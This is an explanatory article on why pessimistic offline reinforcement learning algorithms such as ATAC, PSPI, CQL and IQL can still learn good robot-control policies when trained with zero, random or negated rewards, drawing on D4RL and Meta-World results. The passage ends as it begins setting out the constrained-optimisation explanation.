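# Why pessimistic offline reinforcement learning can succeed with wrong or random rewards

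## Offline reinforcement learning and why it is made pessimistic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that bring in as much reward as possible over time. The program usually learns by trial and error, adjusting its choices as it sees their results. In offline reinforcement learning, it must learn from a fixed log of past behaviour, without experimenting. That suits robotics and healthcare, where letting an untrained program experiment is expensive or dangerous.

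Most modern offline methods are pessimistic, meaning they assign low value to behaviour the log does not cover. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that such methods can often learn good behaviour from logs whose rewards are wrong, though nobody designed them to do so. This is strange given how the methods work and why their designers made them pessimistic.

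### States, actions, rewards and values

Take hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that serves as a standard test problem. The robot should hop forward as fast as it can without falling over. At each time step the program observes the robot's *state* $s$ (its posture and speeds), picks an *action* $a$ (how much torque to apply at the joints) and receives a number, the *reward*. The formula for hopper's reward is

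$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{alive}] + \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.001\,\lVert\tau\rVert^2 .$$

At each step, the robot receives one point for not having fallen, plus its forward speed (distance $\Delta x$ over time $\Delta t$), minus a small penalty for the torque $\tau$ it uses. An episode ends early if the robot sinks below a certain height, tilts too far or moves a joint too fast.

A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the reward function, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of each next state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards, in which a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Li and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.99$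 for hopper. A robot that earns one point per step forever then has a return of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, while one that falls after 20 steps has a return of about 18.

Two functions keep track of this. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

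This is the Bellman equation, and most of the algorithms below are based on it. A neural network, the *critic*, estimates the action values. The difference between the two sides of the equation is the *Bellman error*, and training adjusts the critic to reduce this error on the data. In many designs a second network, the *actor*, represents the policy and learns to pick actions to which the critic assigns high values.

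### What goes wrong without new experience

An offline dataset is a collection of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, each recording a state, the action taken there, the reward received and the next state. The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced them. The simplest way to learn a policy from this data is *behaviour cloning* (BC), which uses supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the state. BC ignores the rewards, so it imitates good and bad actions alike.

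Offline reinforcement learning aims to do better than copying the recorded behavior. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) describe a log in which some trips go from A to B and others from B to C. An algorithm that estimates values can combine these to travel from A to C, even though no recorded trip did so. They call this *stitching*.

The trouble starts with how an algorithm judges alternatives to what the log did. Standard Q-learning trains the critic towards the target

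$$r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

and the maximum runs over every possible action $a'$, including ones that nobody ever tried in that state. For those actions the critic can only extrapolate. Some of its guesses will be too high and some too low, and a maximum picks out the ones that are too high. Suppose every action open to the hopper at some moment is really worth about 60 points. The critic has this roughly right for the logged actions, but it extrapolates 90 for a violent kick that appears nowhere in the data. The target for the step before now contains $0.99 \times 90$, so the mistake spreads backwards through the log, and the actor learns to head for the kick.

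*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains why the same mistake matters much less online, where the robot would try the kick, fall over and lower its estimate. Offline, the robot can't try the kick during training, so nothing corrects the estimate of 90. Fu and colleagues note that standard algorithms' value estimates can diverge even on trajectories from an expert. This is presumably because an expert's log contains so few of the alternatives.

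Kumar and colleagues point out that during training the critic evaluates unfamiliar *actions* but never unfamiliar *states*, because every state it evaluates comes from the log. Unfamiliar states appear only later, when the trained policy runs on the robot and drifts into states that the log doesn't cover.

### How much the log has to cover

$\mu(s,a)$ is the probability that a transition drawn from the data has state $s$ and action $a$. The *data support* is the set of state-action pairs that the data source has some chance of recording, meaning those with $\mu(s,a) > 0$.

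No algorithm can learn a good policy from a log that contains nothing resembling it, so the theory needs some assumption about coverage. Older work often required the data to cover everything. The weaker assumption in Li and colleagues' paper, standard in recent theory, is *single-policy concentrability*:

$$\sup_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} < \infty .$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is the share of its (discounted) time that it spends at the pair $(s,a)$. In words, every pair that the optimal policy visits appears at least occasionally in the data. The data may leave out all other pairs, and it may come from a mix of policies, none of them good.

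The size of the ratio matters as well as its being finite. If the best hopper spends 2% of its time in some stage of a jump and the log spends 0.1% of its time there, the ratio is 20. In the main error bound that Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove, the error from limited data shrinks like $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of transitions and $C$ measures how thin the coverage is. Coverage 20 times thinner therefore needs 20 times as much data for the same guarantee. (Their $C$ is never larger than the density ratio above and can be much smaller, because it counts only the differences that the critic's function class can detect.)

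### Ways of being pessimistic

An offline algorithm cannot find out whether an action missing from its data is good, so a pessimistic algorithm assumes that it is bad. More precisely, it maximises something like a lower bound on the return, and this bound is lower where the data doesn't cover the states and actions involved. Li and colleagues sort the ways of implementing this into five groups.

*Behaviour regularisation* penalises the policy for departing from the behaviour policy. A common penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes this penalty as a way to keep the policy inside the offline distribution. The method is simple and scales well, but it penalises departures regardless of how much reward they earn. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adversarially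 Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this makes such methods more conservative than they need to be.

*Count-based penalties* subtract more from the value estimate when there is less data. PEVI (pessimistic value iteration) uses a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the state-action pair occurs in the log. The penalty for an action with a hundred recorded tries is a tenth of the penalty for an action with one. *OPRIDE* (2026) describes this as a negative bonus added to an ordinary value estimate. Counting works in a small grid world, but in hopper the exact same posture almost never occurs twice, so a practical method needs a substitute for the count.

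*Pruning* removes rare actions from the calculation, so no value propagates back through them. This requires first estimating how rare each state-action pair is, which is hard when states have many dimensions, as Xie and colleagues point out about one such algorithm.

*Adversarial critics* do not need counts. The algorithm considers all value functions that fit the log reasonably well and evaluates the current policy using the one that gives it the lowest value. Where the data pins the values down, these functions agree and the policy is not penalized. Where there is no data, they can differ widely, so the policy can be penalized heavily. Xie and colleagues argue that penalizing each state-action pair separately can make an algorithm so pessimistic that it misses good policies. They instead take the lower bound only once, at the initial state, and require the whole value function to stay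 consistent with the Bellman equation.

Finally, *value penalties* add a term to the critic's training loss that lowers the values of actions the policy tends to choose but that do not appear in the log.

### Five algorithms

The five algorithms in the wrong-reward experiments differ considerably in how pessimistic they are and in how much researchers have proved about them.

**ATAC** (Adversarially Trained Actor Critic) is the adversarial method of Cheng and colleagues. For a given policy $\pi$, the critic $f$ minimises

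$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big] + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,f),$$

where $f(s,\pi)$ is the value of what the policy would do, $f(s,a)$ is the value of what the log did, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the squared Bellman error. The actor then maximises the first term. So the critic looks for a believable story in which the policy is worse than the log, and the actor looks for a policy that does well even in that story. Cheng and colleagues prove that the result is at least as good as the behaviour policy for every $\beta \ge 0$, and the argument is short. The true value function has zero Bellman error, so it is always available to the critic, and the critic's minimum can never overstate the policy's real advantage over the log. If the actor simply copies the behaviour policy, the first term is zero whatever the critic does. An actor that maximises the lower bound therefore ends up at zero or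 above. The proof assumes that the critic's function class contains the true value functions and that the policy class contains the behaviour policy. With a well-chosen $\beta$ and enough data, ATAC also competes with the best policy that the data covers. With $\beta = 0$ the Bellman error vanishes from the formula, the rewards vanish with it, and ATAC becomes a form of imitation.

**PSPI** (Pessimistic Soft Policy Iteration), by Xie and colleagues, is older than ATAC and related to it. It alternates between updating a critic and an actor. The critic minimises $f(s_0,\pi) + \lambda\,\mathcal{E}(f,\pi)$, the policy's own value at the initial state $s_0$ plus a Bellman-error term, without comparing it to the logged data. The actor then raises the probability of each action in proportion to $\exp(\eta f(s,a))$, where $\eta$ is a step size. PSPI is also provably pessimistic and competes with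 any policy the data covers, but its general error bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times the data. The original bound also grew with the number of available actions, which is a problem for a robot with continuous torques. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) removes that dependence. Xie and colleagues ran no benchmark experiments. Cheng and colleagues wrote the first deep-learning version, and Li and colleagues then modified it to minimise the critic over all states in the dataset, not only the initial ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* notes that PSPI's minimax step is hard to implement and that practical versions use more conventional value updates instead. The proofs for both ATAC and PSPI therefore cover idealised algorithms, which the code run on hopper only approximates.

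**CQL** (Conservative Q-Learning), from Kumar and colleagues, is the best-known value penalty. To the usual squared Bellman error it adds

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

which pushes down the values of the actions the policy favours and pulls up the values of the actions in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Kumar and colleagues prove that for large enough $\alpha$ the estimated value of the policy is a lower bound on its true value. This sounds like the pessimism one wants, and partly it is. But the main proof is for critics that can represent every value exactly, with extensions to linear models and to an idealised kind of neural network. For simplicity it also assumes that every action has positive probability in every logged state, which sets aside the untried actions that caused the problem. Li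 and colleagues count ATAC and PSPI as provably pessimistic and put CQL with the algorithms they chose for their popularity among practitioners.

**IQL** (Implicit Q-Learning) avoids the problem by never evaluating untried actions. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum in the Q-learning target with an *expectile*, a kind of uneven average over the logged actions. Let $u$ be the amount by which a logged action's value exceeds the state-value estimate. The loss is $|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2$, so for $\tau > 0.5$ underestimates are weighted more heavily than overestimates. If a state has two equally common logged actions worth 0 and 10, the ordinary average is 5, the expectile for $\tau = 0.7$ is 7 and for $\tau = 0.9$ it is 9. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the value of the best logged action.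 The policy then learns to copy the logged actions, with extra weight on those that beat the state's estimated value. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that offline learning can improve on the data without maximising over unsupported actions. IQL has no penalty that lowers its value estimates and no theorem that they are underestimates, but the weighted copying does hold the policy near the data. Li and colleagues list IQL under behaviour regularisation in one place and describe it as lacking explicit pessimism in another, and both descriptions seem fair.

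**The Decision Transformer** (DT; Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) has no value function. It treats the task as sequence prediction, using the same kind of network as GPT-style language models. The network reads recent states and actions along with the return still to come, and predicts the next action. At test time the user specifies a high return, and the network produces actions that went with high returns in the log. Li and colleagues use the return of a trajectory drawn at random from the top 10% of the dataset. DT has no pessimistic component, but because it is trained to predict logged actions, it should tend to stay close to them. According to Kostrikov and colleagues, cloning methods like this do very poorly on tasks that require stitching.

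### The benchmarks

Fu and colleagues released D4RL, a collection of offline datasets, in 2020. Much of it consists of mazes, kitchen tasks and human demonstrations, because they thought that logs from half-trained programs were a poor model of real data. They still included such logs for three locomotion tasks, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, for consistency with earlier work. Walker2d is a two-legged robot that, like Hopper, can fall and end its episode early. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional running robot whose episodes always last 1,000 steps, and its reward has no bonus for staying alive.

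Each task comes with logs of different quality. The table shows where each log came from and the average score Cheng and colleagues report for the behaviour recorded in it.

| Dataset | Origin of the data | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | a randomly initialised policy | 1.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| medium | one policy whose training stopped early; a million steps | 44.2 | 62.0 | 40.6 |
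| medium-replay | everything recorded in training up to the medium level | 14.9 | 14.8 | 27.1 |
| medium-expert | equal parts expert and weaker data | 64.7 | 82.6 | 64.3 |

Expert datasets come from near-optimal policies. The medium-replay logs have a low average return but contain the most varied behaviour, because the policy kept changing during recording. Fu and colleagues expected that methods that stay close to the behaviour policy might fail on data with many poor trajectories.

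The numbers are *normalized scores*, which make the tasks comparable:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{return of a random policy}}{\text{return of a reference expert}-\text{return of a random policy}} .$$

A random policy scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100. Scores can exceed 100, as when ATAC reaches 114.2 on walker2d's medium-expert data. The score always uses the true reward, even if the algorithm trained on a different one.

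Meta-World is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening drawers, pressing buttons and pushing objects. Li and colleagues made their own logs for 15 of these tasks. Each log has 110 trajectories: 10 from a hand-written script that solves the task, and 100 from the same script with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.5) added to its actions. They shifted and scaled the reward from [0, 10] to [−1, 0]. They ended an episode when the arm reached its goal and flagged the last state as final; failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. They measured success as the share of test episodes in which the arm reached its goal, using 50 goals that do not appear in the data.

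Both benchmarks are still in use. *Minari* (2026), a public library of offline reinforcement learning data, hosts 31 D4RL datasets and 50 for Meta-World. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) tests on the medium and medium-expert logs of all three locomotion tasks.

### What a wrong reward ought to do

Everything so far assumes that the logged rewards are correct. If they are wrong, we would expect a better optimiser to do more damage. For example, if hopper's reward is negated, the bonus for staying alive becomes a penalty. Counting only that penalty, standing forever loses 100 points, while falling over after 20 steps loses about 18, so a competent optimiser should make the robot fall as soon as possible. If the reward is zero everywhere, all policies score the same, and the algorithm has no reason to prefer hopping to falling.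 Random rewards are hardly more help, since they carry no information about which way is forward.

The theorems only cover the reward that the algorithm trains on, and their implications for a negated reward are discouraging. Cheng and colleagues prove that ATAC does at least as well as the behaviour policy on the training reward. If that reward is negated, ATAC does at most as well as the behaviour policy on the true reward. Similarly, PSPI is guaranteed to compete with the best policy in the data, but the best policy under the negated reward is the worst under the true one. Behaviour cloning doesn't use rewards, so it would be unaffected. This reasoning suggests that anyone whose log is full of wrong rewards should discard them and use behaviour cloning.

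## What happened when the rewards were replaced

Li and colleagues tested this advice, and on many datasets it turned out to be bad. They took 30 offline datasets, kept the states and actions, and overwrote the rewards in three ways. The *zero* version gives every transition a reward of 0. The *random* version gives each transition its own draw from the interval between 0 and 1. The *negated* version multiplies each true reward by −1. They trained ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and the Decision Transformer on all three versions and on the original data, then measured how well each policy did the real task. (For the wrong-reward runs on hopper and walker2d they also deleted the terminal transitions, the ones in which the robot falls.)

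Fifteen of the datasets are D4RL logs, five each for hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah. The other fifteen are the Meta-World logs. Every score below is an average over ten training runs with different random seeds, each with 50 test episodes. The paper's figure of around 16,000 trained agents is exactly 16,284, which includes 6,600 trial runs for choosing settings and 384 runs from a separate experiment on safety.

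### ATAC on the D4RL logs

These are ATAC's normalized scores on four of the logs, with behaviour cloning for comparison.

| Dataset | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 26.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 67.9 |
| walker2d-expert | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 | 108.3 |

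The most surprising result is on hopper-medium, where ATAC doubles the logged behaviour's average score of 44.3 without any useful reward. It even scores 7 to 9 points higher than it does with the true reward, and the standard errors are 1.5 points or less, so this isn't noise. Copying the logged behaviour can't explain the result either, because that scores only 53. In this log, a trajectory's score is almost proportional to its length, so a policy can come close to a good score just by keeping the robot from falling.

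On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC scores between 24 and 53 points lower with the wrong rewards than with the true reward. The dataset comes from many different policies, so it contains many ways for the robot to stay up, and Li and colleagues argue that the algorithm then needs a good reward to tell them apart. Still, all three wrong rewards, including the negated one, beat behaviour cloning by a wide margin.

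ATAC fails on halfcheetah-medium-expert with all three wrong rewards, scoring more than 20 points below behaviour cloning and also below the log's average of 64.4. All halfcheetah episodes are equally long, so the algorithm can't infer quality from how long an episode lasts. The medium log for the same robot averages 40.7, so the negated reward seems to have produced a policy about as good as the weaker half of the data. The zero reward's low score is harder to explain, because a zero reward gives no reason to prefer the weaker half.

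On walker2d-expert, replacing the reward makes almost no difference. The dataset contains only near-optimal walking, so any policy that stays close to it does well, including one trained by behavior cloning. This success is therefore weaker evidence than the one on hopper-medium, where the data was mediocre.

The other eleven D4RL logs fit the same pattern. ATAC beat behaviour cloning with all three wrong rewards on seven of the eight non-expert hopper and walker2d logs. The exception is walker2d-medium-expert, where cloning scored 103.0 and ATAC scored 96.8, 93.6 and 72.7. On the five halfcheetah logs, ATAC with a wrong reward never beat cloning by more than 4.4 points. ATAC did better with every wrong reward than with the true one on only two logs, hopper-medium and hopper-random. *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, a web summary of the paper by Li, Misra and colleagues, reports the effect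 "of various degree" for most of the 30 datasets. That description is fair for ATAC on D4RL if ties with behaviour cloning count as successes.

Some of the wins are also small in absolute terms. On walker2d-random, no algorithm scored above 7.2 with any reward, true or false.

### The robots stay upright

The argument at the end of the last section predicted that a negated reward would make the hopper fall as soon as possible. The episode lengths show close to the opposite. Episodes stop at 1,000 steps, and these are the average lengths under ATAC:

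| Dataset | In the data | BC | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 22 | 93 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| hopper-medium | 457 | 541 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 197 | 345 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |
| walker2d-medium | 840 | 895 | 977 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |

In the hopper-random dataset, the robot falls after 22 steps on average. After ATAC trained on this dataset with a reward that penalizes staying alive, the robot stayed up for 959 steps, compared with 79 after training with the true reward. On hopper-medium, the robot also stayed up longer with every wrong reward than with the true one.

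A robot can stay upright without doing the task, as PSPI's results on hopper-medium-replay show. Its robot lasted the full 1,000 steps in every test with both the true and the negated reward, but it scored 101.4 with the true reward and 31.0 with the negated one. A robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would get 1,000 points for being alive and none for speed. That is a score of about 31 on D4RL's hopper scale, where the random policy's return is about −20 and the expert's is about 3,234. So with the negated reward, PSPI had apparently learned to stand still. ATAC's best score on hopper-random, 30.5, also looks like the result of mostly standing.

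Some robots did not even learn to keep an episode going. On walker2d-random, ATAC's episodes ended after 150 to 231 steps. On hopper-medium-expert with random rewards, PSPI averaged 546 steps, fewer than the 622 in the data.

### How the five algorithms compare

The next table gives each algorithm's score with the true reward, followed by the lowest of its three scores with wrong rewards.

| Dataset | BC | ATAC | PSPI | IQL | CQL | DT |
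|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 → 91.5 | 94.5 → 88.4 | 57.4 → 53.1 | 85.0 → 36.9 | 62.4 → 62.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 → 48.1 | 101.4 → 31.0 | 61.0 → 1.5 | 79.7 → 1.9 | 84.0 → 60.7 |
| hopper-expert | 110.6 | 111.1 → 110.7 | 110.9 → 111.0 | 110.3 → 48.5 | 101.2 → 0.7 | 107.2 → 107.7 |
| walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 → 72.7 | 87.7 → 71.2 | 78.4 → 53.3 | 81.4 → 1.2 | 76.6 → 75.5 |
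| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 → 41.0 | 86.7 → 42.2 | 94.8 → 37.9 | 75.2 → 42.4 | 78.8 → 78.3 |

ATAC and PSPI, the two algorithms proven to be pessimistic, handle the replaced rewards best on hopper and walker2d, but both fail on halfcheetah. Both start with 100,000 steps of behaviour cloning before using the critic, so they never have to learn a policy from scratch with a bad reward. This pretraining may help, but it can't explain the rise in score from 53 to above 90 on hopper-medium.

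According to Li and colleagues, IQL is sometimes pessimistic enough to succeed with wrong rewards. On hopper-medium, it scored between 53.1 and 63.0 with wrong rewards, about the same as behavior cloning. Its best case was hopper-medium-expert, where it scored 94.5 with the negated reward, compared with 53.6 for behavior cloning. On the replay logs, its scores mostly fell sharply. The robots it controlled rarely stayed upright much longer than those in the data.

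CQL looks worst with wrong rewards, but probably mainly because the terminal transitions were also deleted. On walker2d-medium, its score dropped from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0, 1.2 and 14.5 with wrong ones, and its robot fell after about 100 steps with the zero or random reward. Giving it ATAC's network architecture did not help. When Li and colleagues kept the true rewards and only deleted the terminal transitions, CQL scored 2.1 on the same log. The deletion also lowered IQL's score on hopper-expert to 24.3 with true rewards, which was lower than with any of the wrong ones. ATAC and PSPI usually changed much less. The table therefore doesn't cleanly rank the algorithms by their sensitivity to rewards. The halfcheetah logs are a fairer test because they have no falls to delete, and there CQL behaves much like the others. On halfcheetah-medium, it scored 42.7 to 43.5 with wrong rewards,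 compared with 42.2 for cloning.

By contrast, the rewards barely affect the Decision Transformer. On hopper-medium, its four scores lie between 62.4 and 63.5. As *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes, the method uses the sum of future rewards as an input that guides the network's choice of action. Wrong rewards have little effect because they change this input but not the action that the network learns to predict.

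With zero rewards, the return given to the Decision Transformer is 0 everywhere, so the method reduces to copying the data. Negated rewards could do more harm, because the user asks for a return typical of the top 10% of trajectories, and under a negated reward those are the ones in which the robot fell early. A Decision Transformer that achieved the requested return would make the robot fall early too. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) reports that the original method fails to match its actual return to the target, which would protect it here. Li and colleagues give a more general explanation, that the method does not explicitly maximise returns.

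The reward still mattered on some datasets. On hopper-medium-replay, the Decision Transformer scored 15 to 23 points higher with the true reward than with the replacements, and on hopper-random, the random reward cut its score from 11.5 to 6.5.

Its results also raise the possibility that part of ATAC's lead over behaviour cloning comes from a weak baseline. With zero rewards, the Decision Transformer imitates the data using the last 20 steps, without any pessimism. It scored 60.7 on hopper-medium-replay, where behaviour cloning scored 26.7, and 89.8 on hopper-medium-expert, where cloning scored 53.6. On walker2d-medium it scored 75.7, almost the same as ATAC's 76.6 with zero rewards. But ATAC still had a large lead on hopper-medium, where it scored 94.0 and the Decision Transformer scored 63.5.

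### The robot-arm tasks

In Meta-World the goal is to finish quickly, so a policy that only keeps going is useless. The logs mix a few clean runs of a working script with many noisy ones. The true reward ranges from −1 to 0 per step, so the negated reward ranges from 0 to 1, and an arm that fumbles for all 500 steps can collect far more of it than one that finishes early. The random reward is misleading in the same way because it is never negative.

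Two tasks show how much the results vary. In peg-insert-side, the arm pushes a peg into a hole, and in drawer-open, it pulls a drawer open. Each cell lists the success rates in percent with true, zero, random and negated rewards, in that order.

| Algorithm | peg-insert-side | drawer-open |
|---|---|---|
| BC (no rewards) | 58 | 88 |
| ATAC | 82 / 88 / 83 / 92 | 72 / 35 / 41 / 69 |
| PSPI | 75 / 73 / 92 / 91 | 61 / 42 / 57 / 74 |
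| IQL | 60 / 61 / 34 / 11 | 93 / 84 / 73 / 52 |
| CQL | 8 / 0 / 2 / 0 | 78 / 66 / 65 / 84 |
| DT | 7 / 0 / 1 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 |

On peg-insert-side, ATAC and PSPI beat cloning with every reward, and ATAC does best with the negated one. The results resemble those on hopper-medium, although the tasks are very different. Successful episodes are flagged as finished, which gives a pessimistic algorithm a target even when the reward discourages success.

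On drawer-open, ATAC and PSPI do worse than behaviour cloning with every reward, including the true one. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting or optimisation errors, since the critic must propagate values back over hundreds of steps. The wrong rewards reduce performance further, but more misleading rewards don't consistently do more harm. ATAC succeeds 69% of the time with the negated reward but only 35% with the zero reward, which is merely uninformative. Standard errors of 7 to 9 points make the smaller differences uncertain.

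The ranking of the algorithms also changes between tasks. The Decision Transformer opens the drawer every time but almost never inserts the peg. IQL's performance declines steadily on both tasks as the reward gets further from the true reward, which is roughly what one would have expected from all five algorithms.

ATAC with the negated reward beat behaviour cloning on nine of the 15 tasks and lost on six. Cloning often does better here than offline reinforcement learning with correct rewards. On bin-picking, a typical loss, cloning succeeds 72% of the time, while ATAC succeeds 41% of the time with the true reward and 37% with the negated one. On box-close, ATAC's success rate was 20% with the true reward and 53% with the negated one, so the true-reward result is not an upper bound.

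### Tuning with the true reward

These numbers need a caveat, because each algorithm except the Decision Transformer has one or two settings that control how pessimistic it is. Li and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 for $\beta$, the weight on the Bellman error in ATAC and PSPI, and for $\alpha$, the penalty weight in CQL. For IQL, they tried two values of the expectile and two of a parameter that controls how strongly the policy favours better actions.

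They made this choice separately for each combination of dataset and reward version. They trained each candidate on two seeds for D4RL or three for Meta-World, kept the one that performed best, and then ran ten new seeds with it. For D4RL, "best" meant the highest normalized score, which is calculated from the true reward. So the negated-reward runs trained on data without true rewards, but the true reward was still used to choose which candidate's results to report.

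Tuning selected very different values of $\beta$ for the different rewards. A smaller $\beta$ gives the reward less weight and moves ATAC towards imitation. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC used $\beta = 100$ with the true reward, 1 with the zero and random rewards, and 0.1 with the negated reward. Across the 15 D4RL logs, tuning selected the smallest $\beta$ for 11 of the negated-reward runs but for only 4 of the true-reward runs.

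A choice among four settings carries at most two bits of information about the true task, far too little to teach a robot to hop, so this tuning can't by itself explain the hopper-medium result. But someone who had only the wrong rewards could not have made the same choice, and would need another rule, such as always using the most pessimistic setting. The published tables give scores only for the chosen settings, so they don't show how much worse a fixed rule would do. The results are best read as showing what pessimistic training can do with a wrong reward when someone can test a few candidates on the real task.

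The ten new seeds at least prevent a lucky tuning run from entering the tables directly. For example, PSPI on hopper-medium-expert with random rewards averaged 101.1 on the two tuning seeds but 58.8 on the ten new ones.

### Replications and extensions

Li and colleagues learned after submission that Shin, Dragan and Brown had already noticed good results with zero and random rewards on D4RL. The closest thing to a later replication, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024), reached the opposite result by design. Choi, Jung and colleagues wanted to test methods that learn a reward from human preferences between pairs of trajectories, and a dataset on which any reward works is useless for that. They therefore built new datasets and checked them with the same three wrong rewards, using IQL with fixed settings and six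 seeds.

Training with the wrong rewards gave far worse results than training with the true one on all 14 datasets. Eight of the eleven Meta-World datasets contain everything an online learner recorded until it succeeded about half the time. On the box-close task, IQL succeeded 93% of the time with the true reward and less than 1% of the time with any wrong one. No wrong reward gave a success rate above 26% on any Meta-World dataset, and the negated reward never gave one above 2.4%. The other three datasets come from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots. The walker in that suite earned a return of 840 with the true reward, 190 with zero rewards, 234 with random rewards and 29 with negated rewards.

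Drawer-open appears in both studies, and the contrast is useful. These are IQL's success rates in percent:

| Data for drawer-open | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: a working script, with and without noise | 93 | 84 | 73 | 52 |
| Choi and colleagues: an online learner's training history | 100 | 26 | 22 | 0 |

The algorithm and task are the same, but most of the robustness is gone. The data is probably the reason, because a training history contains a lot of incompetent behaviour that a policy can imitate while staying well within the logged data. The studies also differ in tuning and in how they scale the rewards, so the comparison isn't controlled. Choi and colleagues kept datasets *because* the reward mattered, so their results show that failure is easy to produce, but not how common it is. The results are also weak evidence about ATAC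 and PSPI, which did much better than IQL on the original replay logs.

Other researchers have since encountered the effect and designed their experiments around it, though none set out to test it. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains IQL with zeroed rewards on every task as a reference point. On most tasks, zeroed rewards give the lower bound on performance and true rewards give the upper bound, but on purely expert data, such as walker2d-expert, the reward has little effect on the algorithms. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the datasets of Choi and colleagues because random or constant rewards fail on them. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) runs its main tests on the DeepMind Control Suite for a similar reason.

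*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) studies a method in which patients label rewards to steer an algorithm that controls their blood sugar. The researchers negated the labels on a growing share of the data, and performance held up surprisingly well, deteriorating significantly only when all of the labels were negated. The paper suggests that pessimism explains this tolerance but does not isolate its effect. ATAC, by contrast, withstood a complete reversal of the rewards on hopper-medium.

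*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling* (2024) describes a factory-scheduling experiment in which a version of CQL with five times the usual penalty coped with badly scaled rewards for the first 25,000 training steps and then got worse. The paper attributes the early success to the survival instinct, Li and colleagues' name for pessimism's pull towards behaviour the data covers. But a badly scaled reward still ranks schedules correctly, so this is a much milder test than negating the reward.

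The size of the wrong rewards matters too. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) replaced a share of the rewards in robot datasets with random numbers. Small random numbers did little harm, in line with what Li and colleagues saw, but large ones made the algorithms fail. The researchers multiplied the range by 30 to get corruption worth studying. Li and colleagues drew their random rewards from between 0 and 1, a range no wider than the bonus hopper gets for being alive, so their results don't show what much larger random rewards would do.

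Li and colleagues proposed two extensions that still look open. One is model-based offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from the log to predict the environment, then uses those predictions to train a policy. Their theory covers several such algorithms, but they didn't test any. The other is data in which the robot sees camera images instead of exact positions and speeds.

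## How pessimism creates an incentive to stay within the data

A hopper trained with ATAC stayed upright for 959 steps, even though its reward penalised staying alive. Li and colleagues explain such results as a side effect of pessimism. Because an action's value includes later rewards, an algorithm that assigns low value to whatever the dataset doesn't cover also assigns low value to actions within the dataset that later lead outside it. Maximising these values therefore creates an incentive to stay within the data support over the long term. They call this incentive the *survival instinct*, though it is a property of an optimisation problem and doesn't involve an actual drive.

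### The constrained problem

The exact claim is that pessimistic training on the data reward $\tilde r$ approximately solves this problem:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r}(d_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{c_\mu}(d_0) \le 0, \qquad c_\mu(s,a) = \mathbb{1}[\mu(s,a)=0].$$

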